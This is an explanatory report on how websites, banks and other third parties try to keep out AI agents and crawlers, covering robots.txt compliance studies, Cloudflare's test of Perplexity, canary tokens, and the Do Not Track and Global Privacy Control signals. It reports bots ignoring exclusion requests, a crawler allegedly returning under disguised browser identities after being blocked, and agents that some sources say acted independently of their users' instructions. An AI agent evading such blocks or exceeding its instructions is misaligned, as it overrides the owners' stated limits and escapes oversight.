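# How third parties can signal and enforce boundaries against AI agents they did not deploy

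## Who is trying to keep AI agents out, and what can they use?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or logging in, to reach a goal that a user has set. These actions affect third parties, which neither deployed the agent nor told it what to do. For example, an agent that books a table opens a restaurant's website, and an agent that pays a bill logs in to a bank. Many third parties welcome the business, but others want agents to stay out. They can ask agents to stay out, put up technical obstacles or turn to the law, but each option depends on something they may not have.

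The problem reached ordinary consumers in autumn 2026. Meta had released a personal agent called Muse in September, and OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the company Instinct did similar tasks. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) excerpts a 17 October article in The Verge, which reported that websites were blocking users of all four. Yelp, the review site, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and the brokerage Charles Schwab keep them out of customer accounts, and Amazon had already shut out Muse. Some users' agents also stopped working at Cars.com and Amtrak, though it is unclear whether this was deliberate.

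The banks have given the fullest explanations. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited security. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, also raised liability, according to *划清界限* ("drawing a clear line", 2026) from the Chinese finance site 金融界. He said that neither the firm nor its client controls a third-party agent, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when one goes wrong. Yelp's reason seems more commercial. It licensed its reviews and photos to OpenAI on 24 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT gains Yelp table booking*, and a company that sells its data to one AI firm is unlikely to let another firm's agent collect it for free. Delta's motive is less clear.

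None of the financial firms refuses AI altogether. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab took the same position within a week: authorized connections may read balances, but outside agents may not move money. Schwab's connection runs through a server it controls, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to reach outside tools and data. In May, the broker Robinhood went much further by letting customers connect third-party agents that trade shares without asking for approval each time (Cohen, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, 2026). So the banks mainly object to agents that log in as the customer, using a password the customer has given them.

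### The four parties

Every case of this kind involves a user who gives the agent its task, a company that builds and offers the agent (the provider), the agent itself, and the third party. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares the arrangement to hiring a broker or an estate agent. The user is the principal, and the agent is an intermediary that may know too little or pursue the goal badly. Unlike a human broker, an AI agent is typically built and managed by a company. This matters to third parties because responsibility for a bad act may lie with the user, the provider, or both.

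A bank has a contract with its customer but often has none with the agent's provider, and it cannot have one with the agent itself, which is software. It could punish the customer by closing the account, but it strongly prefers not to. To complain to the provider, it must first identify the provider. One bank executive told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that it is a struggle to tell one agent from another, or to tell an agent that a customer authorized from one that went rogue and got into the account.

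Some third parties have no website. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may receive code that someone's agent wrote. A person in a video meeting may find another participant's note-taking agent on the call, and anyone with an email address may get messages that no human wrote. Mills reports that agents have also contacted banks' call centers. The employee who answers can object or hang up, but doesn't have the server that nearly all existing tools require for posting a rule or installing a filter.

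### One purchase, from the shop's side

Suppose a user asks her agent for running shoes, in her size and under $100, from a shop where she already has an account. Suppose first that the agent is local, meaning it runs on her laptop and inside her browser.

The agent opens the shop's home page. The shop's server receives a request from her home network address, along with the cookie that keeps her logged in and her browser's usual user-agent string (the name a program gives itself when it requests a page, which it can falsify). The agent then has to work out what is on the page. Some agents take screenshots, and web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* warns developers that the model may miss a button smaller than about 8 square pixels, and that an "Add to cart" button that moves from page to page will confuse it. *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan,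 2026) points out that agents also use the descriptions developers write for screen readers and other assistive technology. The agent searches for shoes, opens a product page, clicks "Add to cart" and goes to the checkout, where the shop has her address and card on file. It may ask her to confirm before it places the order.

To the shop, it looks as if a known customer has bought shoes on her usual device. Only the way the agent clicks and how fast it moves might reveal that an agent made the purchase.

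A hosted agent doing the same errand runs on computers that its provider controls, so its first request comes from a data center, perhaps from an address that many other users' agents share. The request carries no cookie, so the shop can't tell whose errand this is, and often it never finds out. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of the agent requests in that firm's data went to product and search pages rather than to checkout. To buy something, the agent has to log in, either with a password that the user has given it or by having her take control for that step. The shop then sees a familiar account log in from an unfamiliar machine, as it would if someone had stolen the password.

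A site owner can therefore block many hosted agents by blocking their providers' IP address ranges. This does not stop local agents, and blocking the browser or home IP address they use would also shut out the customer. Hosted agents may not identify themselves, either. According to *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026), most personal assistants run an ordinary browser on their own machine and log in much as a person would. Banks detect them afterwards from the IP address, the device and browser reported in the request, and where the visitor clicked and paused.

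### Why rules for crawlers fit agents badly

For decades, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that named automated programs should leave alone. They wrote it for crawlers, which automatically collect many pages for a search index or for training AI. A crawler returns repeatedly under a stable name, and nobody is waiting for the page it requests.

User-triggered fetchers, which retrieve a page because a person has just asked for something, already strain this scheme. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how content creators try to protect their work, treats OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, as one type of AI crawler, alongside those that gather training data and those that serve search engines. But ChatGPT-User fetches pages in response to users' questions, so OpenAI can argue that it is more like a browser than a crawler. Yelp runs its own fetcher, YelpBot,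 which visits a page to build a preview card when someone shares a link. Known Agents' directory entry *What is YelpBot?* lists it as not expected to follow robots.txt.

Robots.txt suits agents less well, for two reasons. First, its rules identify a program by its user-agent string, and an agent in an ordinary browser has no string of its own. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon had this problem with Muse and relied on its Conditions of Use instead. Second, robots.txt rules cover pages, while third parties care about what an agent does on them. A bank that is willing to let software read a balance but not transfer it cannot express that in a list of addresses. A shop could list its checkout page, but not the condition that an agent buy only after the customer has confirmed.

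### Why refuse a customer's software?

Banks cite security as their reason for keeping agents out, and the concern is serious. An agent with a customer's login can do whatever the customer can, and the customer may have authorized it to buy things or move money. Sources told Mills that some agents had tried to take actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions, although a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Most banks require humans to log in to their own accounts, so even an agent that follows its user's instructions breaks their rules by logging in.

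But the firms that cite security also have commercial interests at stake. According to Cohen, fear of Muse drove Schwab's shares down more than 6% in a single session, and Schwab is now rolling out its own assistant, Charley. Srinivasan (2026) notes in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that Amazon has launched a protocol for agents that make purchases. The security argument could still be right, but better security alone might not persuade these firms to let agents in.

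The commercial worry is called the "DoorDash problem", after the food delivery company. *The DoorDash problem and the great AI browser fight* explains that if people send an AI to order a sandwich, the ads, upsells and loyalty programs on the company's site stop working, and the company becomes an interchangeable supplier of sandwiches. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*, thinks businesses are mainly defending their direct relationship with the customer against an intermediary that would answer the customer's questions, keep the data and take a share of the margin.

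Server load is a stronger complaint against crawlers than against agents, at least so far. Some AI crawlers have hit websites hard enough to stretch their bandwidth to the limit, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*. At Schwab, by contrast, Wurster spoke of a particular agent trying to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, which no server would notice. (Wurster took the low figures to mean that few clients want such agents. The count can only include agents that Schwab recognized, though, and one that passed for the customer would not be in it.)

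Users have an opposing interest, since they have chosen to delegate a chore and have often paid for the account the agent is trying to use. According to Neely's summary, Meta responds to the blocks by arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. Ginzburg adds that the business may never find out, because the agent books elsewhere and the customer never learns that there was another option. Ginzburg's company builds agents, so he has an incentive to emphasize what businesses lose by refusing them, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. Users with disabilities have a further stake because agents and assistive technology rely on some of the same page structure. A site that scrambles its pages to defeat agents risks making them unusable with a screen reader.

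Some of the refusals are accidental. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch report of 6 October, describes human-verification prompts hindering agents even at Walmart, which had agreed to let Muse shop there.

### What barriers, law and signals each need

A barrier is a technical measure, such as a login wall, a limit on requests, or a puzzle meant for humans, that stops or slows visitors whether or not they are willing to comply. It only works if the site can tell which visitors to stop. Ginzburg's company sent simulated assistants to the sites of more than 1,500 organizations, where they identified themselves and read only public pages. By 23 October, 26% of the sites had blocked them. An assistant that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser might not have been blocked. Blocking agents that identify themselves therefore gives providers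 a reason not to disclose what their software is. One proposed remedy is Web Bot Auth, a draft standard by which automated programs sign their requests so that sites can recognize them, but it only identifies programs whose operators choose to sign.

To take legal action, a third party needs a rule that covers the conduct, a defendant it can identify, and enough money and patience to pursue the case. Mills found that banks were rapidly rewriting their terms of service. Those terms give a bank a rule to enforce against customers who accepted them, but they may not bind the company that built the agent. A volunteer maintainer or the recipient of an unwanted email may have no terms to enforce. Legal action also tends to come after the agent has placed the order or moved the money.

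An exclusion signal is a request to stay out, written in machine-readable form or plain language. It costs almost nothing to post, and whoever posts it doesn't need to detect agents. But it works only if the agent finds it, recognizes that it applies, and obeys, either because its provider built it to or because the model decides to. Compliance is generally voluntary; Columbia Journalism Review describes ignoring robots.txt as bad etiquette but not illegal. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes a file of permissions written for agents, accepts that some agents will break the rules regardless. It argues that signals are still useful because a site can welcome the agents that comply and concentrate on blocking the rest. This approach is worthwhile only if many agents comply. The paper suggests that many probably would if given the chance, because many major search crawlers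 respect robots.txt.

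## How well has robots.txt been obeyed?

Nobody enforces robots.txt, so its record is the best available evidence on whether the makers of automated programs will honor a request. Search engines mostly obeyed it, while AI companies have a more mixed record. Several of their training crawlers stay away when a site bans them outright, but ChatGPT's page fetcher, which used to obey such bans, now often ignores them.

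### How the file works

A site owner saves robots.txt as plain text at the top level of the site, and a crawler that follows the protocol downloads it before reading anything else. A shop's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Allow: /checkout/help
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The first line names GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. "Disallow: /" covers the whole site, because every path begins with a slash. The asterisk starts a second group of rules, for any program the file does not name elsewhere. Those programs should skip the checkout pages but may read the checkout help page. Two rules match that page's address, and the longer one applies. The last line specifies a 30-second delay between requests. Crawl-delay is not part of the official standard, though many sites use it.

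A site owner can easily ban fewer programs than intended. OpenAI's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, does not match the name "GPTBot", so it falls under the asterisk rule and may read everything outside the checkout. To keep out all of OpenAI's programs, the owner must list each one by name or ban all bots.

*RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), the official standard since 2022, also allows a crawler to read the whole site if the server responds that robots.txt is unavailable. If the server has broken down, the crawler must assume that everything is off limits. A crawler may keep a copy of the file, but normally for no more than 24 hours.

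The standard is explicit that none of this controls access: "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Owners who need real control should use something like a password, and they should remember that listing a private path in a public file shows everyone where it is. The wording even became a little weaker before publication. An IETF (2022) draft from that June had rules that crawlers were "expected to obey", and the final text has rules that they are "requested to honor". (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, is the body that publishes the standard.)

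### Why search engines went along with it

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed his site. He offered it as a "partial solution" in *Important*, an email to a web developers' mailing list early in 1994, and reported that the major robot writers were in favor. By the time he presented a revised version that July in *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994), most robots in operation either used it or had promised to. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records a consensus among most robot writers and warns that the standard is "not enforced by anybody". Robot writers were probably more willing to comply because they were few and had agreed to the rules themselves.

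The search companies that came later had a commercial reason to comply. In *terms.txt*, Chowdhury (2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which sites let crawlers read their pages and search engines sent back visitors, who saw ads and bought subscriptions. An engine that ignored robots.txt risked losing the goodwill of the sites it depended on. Owners also had little reason to ban search engines from pages they wanted people to find, so the engines gave up little by obeying most requests. Their good record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks of how companies behave when obeying a ban means giving up something they want.

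For 25 years the protocol had no official status, and developers interpreted it in somewhat different ways, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Google pushed to make it a formal standard, and three of RFC 9309's four authors list Google as their address.

AI weakened the bargain on both sides. A crawler that collects training data sends no visitors back, and few people follow the source links in AI answers. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of the searches that showed one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since searches that produce summaries may involve different kinds of questions.

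Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, measures how many pages each AI or search company's crawlers request for every visitor that company sends to a site. According to Chowdhury, the mid-2026 figures were about 5 for Google, about 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and below 2,000 for Anthropic, whose figure had been 286,000 in January 2025. These ratios probably overstate the imbalance because visits from apps often do not show where they came from. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells tools for blocking crawlers. But only a very large error could account for the gap between Google and the AI companies.

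So a site now loses less by banning an AI company's crawler, and obeying the ban hurts the company more. Google is an exception because its main crawler feeds both search and AI products, and a site cannot block it without giving up most of its search visitors.

### Which bots obey which rules

In the most detailed test, run at Duke University in early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025) used four versions of robots.txt on one busy university site, each for two weeks, and recorded what visiting bots did. The first version disallowed only a few addresses. The second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third disallowed everything except one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. At the university's request, eight bots, mostly search crawlers such as Googlebot and Bingbot, were exempt from the last two versions.

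For the two bans, a bot's score is the share of its requests that robots.txt allowed, counting requests for robots.txt itself as allowed. For the delay, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Scores averaged 0.62 for the delay, 0.31 for the partial ban and 0.26 for the total ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules.

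This conclusion needs some care, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between requests before they were asked to, and a bot that made only one request counted as compliant. The paper also tests whether each bot behaved differently than it did under the first version of the file. Six bots improved by a statistically significant amount when asked to slow down, while twelve did under the partial ban and twelve under the total ban, though a few of these changes were tiny.

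The differences between individual bots are more useful than the averages. This table gives the scores for nine of them:

| Bot | Operator and purpose | Promised to obey? | Partial ban | Total ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | Yes | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | No | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
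| Applebot | Apple, AI search | Yes | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | No | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, fetching for users | Yes | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| SkypeUriPreview | Microsoft, link previews | Yes | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| HeadlessChrome | Anyone, automated browsing | Unknown | 0.28 | 0.01 |

An operator's promise that its bot will obey robots.txt is a useful but unreliable guide to what the bot will do. Under the total ban, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot obeyed as promised, but Applebot did not. An earlier and much smaller test, in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, had more encouraging results. Seven AI bots visited, and the six whose operators had promised obedience obeyed. The seventh, Bytespider, did not obey, and its operator had not promised that it would.

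ChatGPT-User showed no measurable reaction to the partial ban but obeyed the total ban perfectly, although it fetched robots.txt in both periods. GPTBot also obeyed the partial ban much less fully than the total one. The reason for the difference is unclear for both bots.

Most of the link-preview bots scored close to zero under both bans, though Meta's scored 0.28 and 0.38. Like Yelp's preview bot, these bots fetch a page because somebody has shared its address, so AI assistants are not the only user-triggered programs that ignore robots.txt.

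Search crawlers have a good reputation, but as a group they scored only 0.19 under the total ban. Four of the smaller ones, from Coc Coc, Huawei, the Allen Institute for AI and Seznam, scored 0.93 or more, so others must have pulled the average down. If those others included the crawlers exempted from the ban, the exempted crawlers were reading pages with permission.

During the total ban, 15 of 47 bots never fetched robots.txt. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked it at least once a week. A site owner who adds a new ban may therefore wait a long time before some bots read it.

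### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of disguising its crawlers. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had banned it in robots.txt and blocked its two declared bots. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes Cloudflare's test. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots at the network level. It then asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity answered with details of their content.

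According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, more requests arrived that were identified as coming from Chrome on a Mac, using changing addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the ban from the file but returned a block page, and ChatGPT-User stopped again, with no sign of another bot taking its place.

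CyberScoop reports that a Perplexity spokesperson called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch", said that the screenshots showed "that no content was accessed", and denied that the bot was Perplexity's. In a longer reply, covered in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company argued that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's. It said that it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that its assistant is not a crawler, because the assistant fetches pages only in response to users' questions and does not keep them for training. Montti, in *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants*, finds this argument strong.

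Both companies have money at stake. Cloudflare's later post *Content Independence Day, one year on* promotes the company's own enforcement tools as "far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt". Cloudflare's traffic estimate is weaker evidence than its test domains, because the estimate depends on a fingerprinting method that outsiders cannot easily check. If Perplexity did describe pages that no search engine had indexed, some program must have fetched them for it, and the BrowserBase explanation does not rule that out. The argument about users' questions might excuse ignoring robots.txt, but not returning under another name after being blocked.

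### What changed in 2026

ChatGPT-User passed both the Duke and Cloudflare tests of a total ban, but later figures from TollBit, which helps publishers monitor AI bots and charge them for access, are much worse. In the last quarter of 2025, 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes took content from sites that had explicitly blocked it in robots.txt, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User opened off-limits pages on almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it, and the shares for Bytespider and Youbot were similar (Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*).

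PPC Land reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed the commitment to follow robots.txt from its documentation for ChatGPT-User. The quarter with the 42% figure was mostly over by then, so the bot's behavior had probably changed before the documentation did. TollBit's publishers are not a random sample of websites, but a difference in samples seems unlikely to explain a shift this large.

TollBit's figures for all AI bots are harder to interpret. According to its *State of the Bots* (2025), the share of AI requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit's figure for the end of that year was 30%. Part of the increase could come from site owners banning more bots. When more sites ban a bot that ignores robots.txt, more of its requests count as bypasses, even if its behavior hasn't changed.

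For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached disallowed pages. This figure seems to measure something different from the 30%, so it isn't evidence of an improvement. TollBit treats any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, including requests from bots whose operators openly say robots.txt does not apply to them.

The 2026 report draws on a sample of 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. Bots ignored the median European site's instructions nearly three times as often as the median North American site's, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Neither Cloudflare nor DataDome, another company that sells bot blocking, sees the same regional gap in how much AI bots scrape. TollBit's mix of customers may explain part of the gap.

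Nearly everyone who publishes such figures sells protection against bots. New York University's Engelberg Center, which does not, surveyed people who run online collections and also found that robots.txt does not currently prevent bots from overwhelming a site. Many respondents noticed the growth in bot traffic only when it knocked their collections offline.

### How many sites exclude AI programs

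Across the web as a whole, few sites ban AI programs by name. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 popular landing pages and finds that 12.7% have a rule against a named AI crawler. Another 27.2% ban any bot, including AI crawlers, that they do not specifically allow. Only 1.8% explicitly welcome AI crawlers. Zyte sells web scraping services, so its commercial interest is opposed to TollBit's, but these figures are simple counts of public files.

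Popular sites are more likely to have a policy. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites in July 2025. Bans also cover a large share of the text that AI companies want most. Chowdhury cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 domains behind three major training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from the most actively maintained sites that was covered by bans on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter. Some of these sites had terms of service that forbade what their robots.txt allowed, or the reverse.

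News sites ban AI crawlers far more often than most other sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI programs, and misinformation sites named fewer than one. The gap is recent, as only 23% of the reputable sites had such a ban in September 2023.

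AI companies that obey robots.txt lose crawler access to a large part of the reliable news but can still crawl nearly all of the misinformation. Licensing deals with publishers make up for some of this loss, while a company that ignores robots.txt avoids the loss without paying anyone.

Bans can also hurt the sites that impose them. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers, according to PPC Land. The loss showed up in data on human browsing, so fewer bot visits don't fully explain it. Publishers may therefore allow AI crawlers they would rather block.

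### What server logs miss

The evidence for obedience is strongest for a fairly narrow group of bulk crawlers that use their own name, belong to a company that has promised to obey, and face a total ban. Even for these crawlers, the absence of visits in a server log doesn't prove obedience. If a site bans GPTBot and GPTBot stops appearing, OpenAI may have obeyed, but GPTBot may also have had no plans to return, or OpenAI may have obtained the same pages in some other way.

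In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced web content after bots had collected it. They built 20 websites about invented people and organizations and served slightly different facts to every visiting bot. For example, one bot might be served a page saying that Alice comes from New York, and another a page saying Los Angeles. They then asked AI chatbots about Alice. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", its information had come, directly or indirectly, from the second bot's visit.

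The method worked for 18 chatbots. Six of them repeated facts that the sites had given only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. One of these, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to rotate through a long list of browser names. Ten chatbots repeated facts that the sites had given to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, in many cases with no public sign that the AI company used that search engine. A site might have to leave the search engine as well to keep its pages out of those chatbots.

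Seiden and colleagues then banned all bots in robots.txt. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from the sites, and they also did so in a separate test with the sites offline. Only Duck.ai, the chatbot of the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped repeating the content in both tests. The chatbots or the search engines had probably stored the pages before the ban, so these results do not show that anyone broke the rule. A ban does not remove copies that crawlers have already collected, so a site's content can keep appearing in chatbot answers even if every bot obeys.

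Logs can also lead readers to blame the wrong company, because any program can call itself Googlebot. Kim and colleagues checked which network each request came from and found possible impostors for 18 well-known bots. Impostors were rare for most of these bots. Only 33 of the 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name looked suspicious, for example, so impostors cannot explain most of the violations at Duke. However, the university already filtered out some fakes, and a site without such filters may see more.

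All of these methods work only if a bot has a name or leaves a trace in a chatbot's answers. A local agent that shops through its user's own browser has no such name and leaves no such trace, so a site owner cannot tell from the log whether it ignored a request to stay out.

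## Why did Do Not Track fail, and has legal force made Global Privacy Control work?

Robots.txt has no law behind it, so its record is little help in judging what a legal duty would add. Two browser signals, Do Not Track (DNT) and its successor, Global Privacy Control (GPC), are more useful for that. Both let people ask websites to limit the use of their data, and browsers send them in almost the same way. Most companies ignored DNT, which they had no duty to obey. California made GPC binding, and far more sites respond to it than to DNT. Even so, in the most detailed study, fewer than half of the sites that researchers could check opted visitors out completely.

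### How Do Not Track worked

Do Not Track (DNT) was a header, a line of information that a browser sends when it requests a page. "DNT: 1" meant that the person objected to tracking, and "DNT: 0" that they consented to it. A missing header meant that they had expressed no preference. Unlike robots.txt, which a crawler has to fetch, DNT arrived with the request itself, so website operators could not claim that they hadn't found it.

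Much of the tracking comes from companies the visitor has never heard of. A news site and a shoe shop may both carry code from the same advertising firm. The code stores a cookie, a small file containing an identifying number, in the visitor's browser, so the firm can tell that the same person visited both sites. Hundreds of firms do this, and hardly anyone has the patience to opt out of each one.

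In 2007, consumer groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make advertisers register the domains they tracked people from. In July 2009, researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm tried a simpler approach, a Firefox add-on that sent a do-not-track header. The FTC called for a do-not-track system in December 2010. Firefox added the header in March 2011, and Internet Explorer, Safari, Opera and Chrome had it by the end of 2012.

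Agreeing on what websites should do with the header took much longer. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, set up a working group in September 2011. The group wrote *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (W3C, 2019) on the header and *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (W3C, 2019) on how to comply with it. Neither became an official standard. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 and republished both documents as notes. Jia (2019), who announced the closure for the W3C, explained that "adoption has not proceeded".

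Apple dropped DNT from Safari two months later because trackers could use the setting to help tell one browser from another, which made people who turned it on slightly easier to track. Mozilla removed the header from Firefox in February 2025 and recommends GPC instead.

### The fight over Microsoft's default

The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, had agreed with the US government to honor the DNT signal when a person had chosen to send it. Then in 2012 Microsoft decided that Internet Explorer 10 would send "DNT: 1" for everyone who accepted the "Express" settings when installing it.

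On 1 October 2012 the board of the Association of National Advertisers (2012) wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, asking him to reverse the company's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default. The board warned that the default would make its members' advertising less effective and so reduce the amount of content online. Eight days later the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented more than 5,000 companies, published its *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings*. The statement said that companies in the alliance's program did not have to honor a signal that a browser had set automatically, and that the program's enforcement bodies would not penalize anyone for ignoring one. The alliance argued that such a signal "represents browser-manufacturer choice", in a passage quoted in Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*.

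Some of DNT's supporters agreed. Roy Fielding, who had helped write the specification, changed the code of Apache, a widely used web server program, so that it would ignore DNT from Internet Explorer 10. He argued that the signal protected nobody unless companies believed that a real person had set it. (Apache's developers disabled his change a month later.)

Fielding had a point, because a company receiving "DNT: 1" from Internet Explorer 10 could not tell whether the person had thought about tracking or had just clicked through an installer. But the advertisers' letter to Microsoft suggests that they cared more about money than consent. A default in a major browser would have cost them far more than a signal that few people turn on, and they withdrew their promise to honor the signal from that browser before they lost the money.

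Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track (DNT) by default in April 2015, which removed the advertisers' stated objection. Websites still did not adopt DNT, so the default was probably not the main reason it failed.

### Why companies could ignore it

The more basic problem with DNT was that sites did not have to obey it. California law required them only to disclose whether they honored the signal (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, *Websites’ Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*). A site could satisfy the law by announcing that it ignored DNT, and many did. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) used a language model to classify 933 privacy policies. Nearly a third stated that the site did not honor DNT, and about 2% stated that it did.

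There was also no agreed meaning of "track". Browsers had been sending the header for years before the working group finished defining compliance, and even then its document only set out practices to which a server "may claim adherence". A newspaper that counts its own readers might say that it respects DNT, and so might an advertising firm that keeps collecting data but stops using it to choose ads. Someone who took "do not track" literally would disagree with both.

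People also couldn't easily see when a company had ignored their request. A technically minded visitor could find an advertising cookie in her browser, but she couldn't see what the company did with the data on its own servers. The DNT specification let sites declare whether they honored the signal, but she would have had to trust what they declared.

Of these causes, the lack of a legal duty and the cost of compliance probably contributed most to Do Not Track's failure, because companies had a financial reason to ignore the signal and no legal reason to obey it. The signal's vague meaning and the hidden violations would have mattered more under a legal duty, since a regulator would have struggled to prove a breach. GPC helps to test this explanation because it came with a legal duty and a clearer meaning, but left the cost in place.

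### What GPC changed

Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University and Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law proposed GPC in 2020. They worked with *The New York Times*, Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and other organizations, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025). GPC is even simpler than DNT. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" or nothing, and code on the page can read the same setting. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox have it built in, and more than 50 million people had it turned on by 2023, according to *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (Charatan, 2023).

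The main difference is that GPC refers to an existing right. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, lets residents opt out of the "sale" or "sharing" of their personal information. A sale can be an exchange for anything of value, not only money. Sharing means passing data to another company to target ads based on a person's activity across sites, even if nobody pays. So a shop that lets an advertising firm collect its visitors' identifiers may be selling or sharing their data under the law.

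These definitions don't cover everything people might mean by tracking, but they give a regulator something to enforce. People also seem to understand the request. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (Zimmeck et al.) reports a survey in which 81% of participants correctly understood what GPC does and 94% would turn it on.

The CCPA applies to for-profit businesses that operate in California and have annual revenue of at least $25 million, handle the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households, or make at least half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. In 2021 the state's attorney general confirmed that these businesses must treat GPC as a valid opt-out (*Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, 2025). California also has a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy.

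The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which combines existing rules with proposed changes, gives examples of how a business must handle an opt-out signal. In one, Noelle has an account with an online retailer whose default settings allow it to sell her data. She turns on an opt-out signal and visits the site while logged in. The retailer must apply the opt-out to her browser, her account and any offline sales of her data. It may tell her that the signal conflicts with her account settings and ask whether she consents to the sale, but it must honor the signal unless she does. Another customer, Angela, later logs in from a device that sends no signal, and the retailer may not treat the missing signal as consent.

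The text also addresses the argument that defeated Microsoft's default. A signal is valid if it uses a format that businesses commonly recognize and its provider makes clear that it opts people out of sale and sharing. A business apparently can't refuse such a signal just because it doubts that the person chose it.

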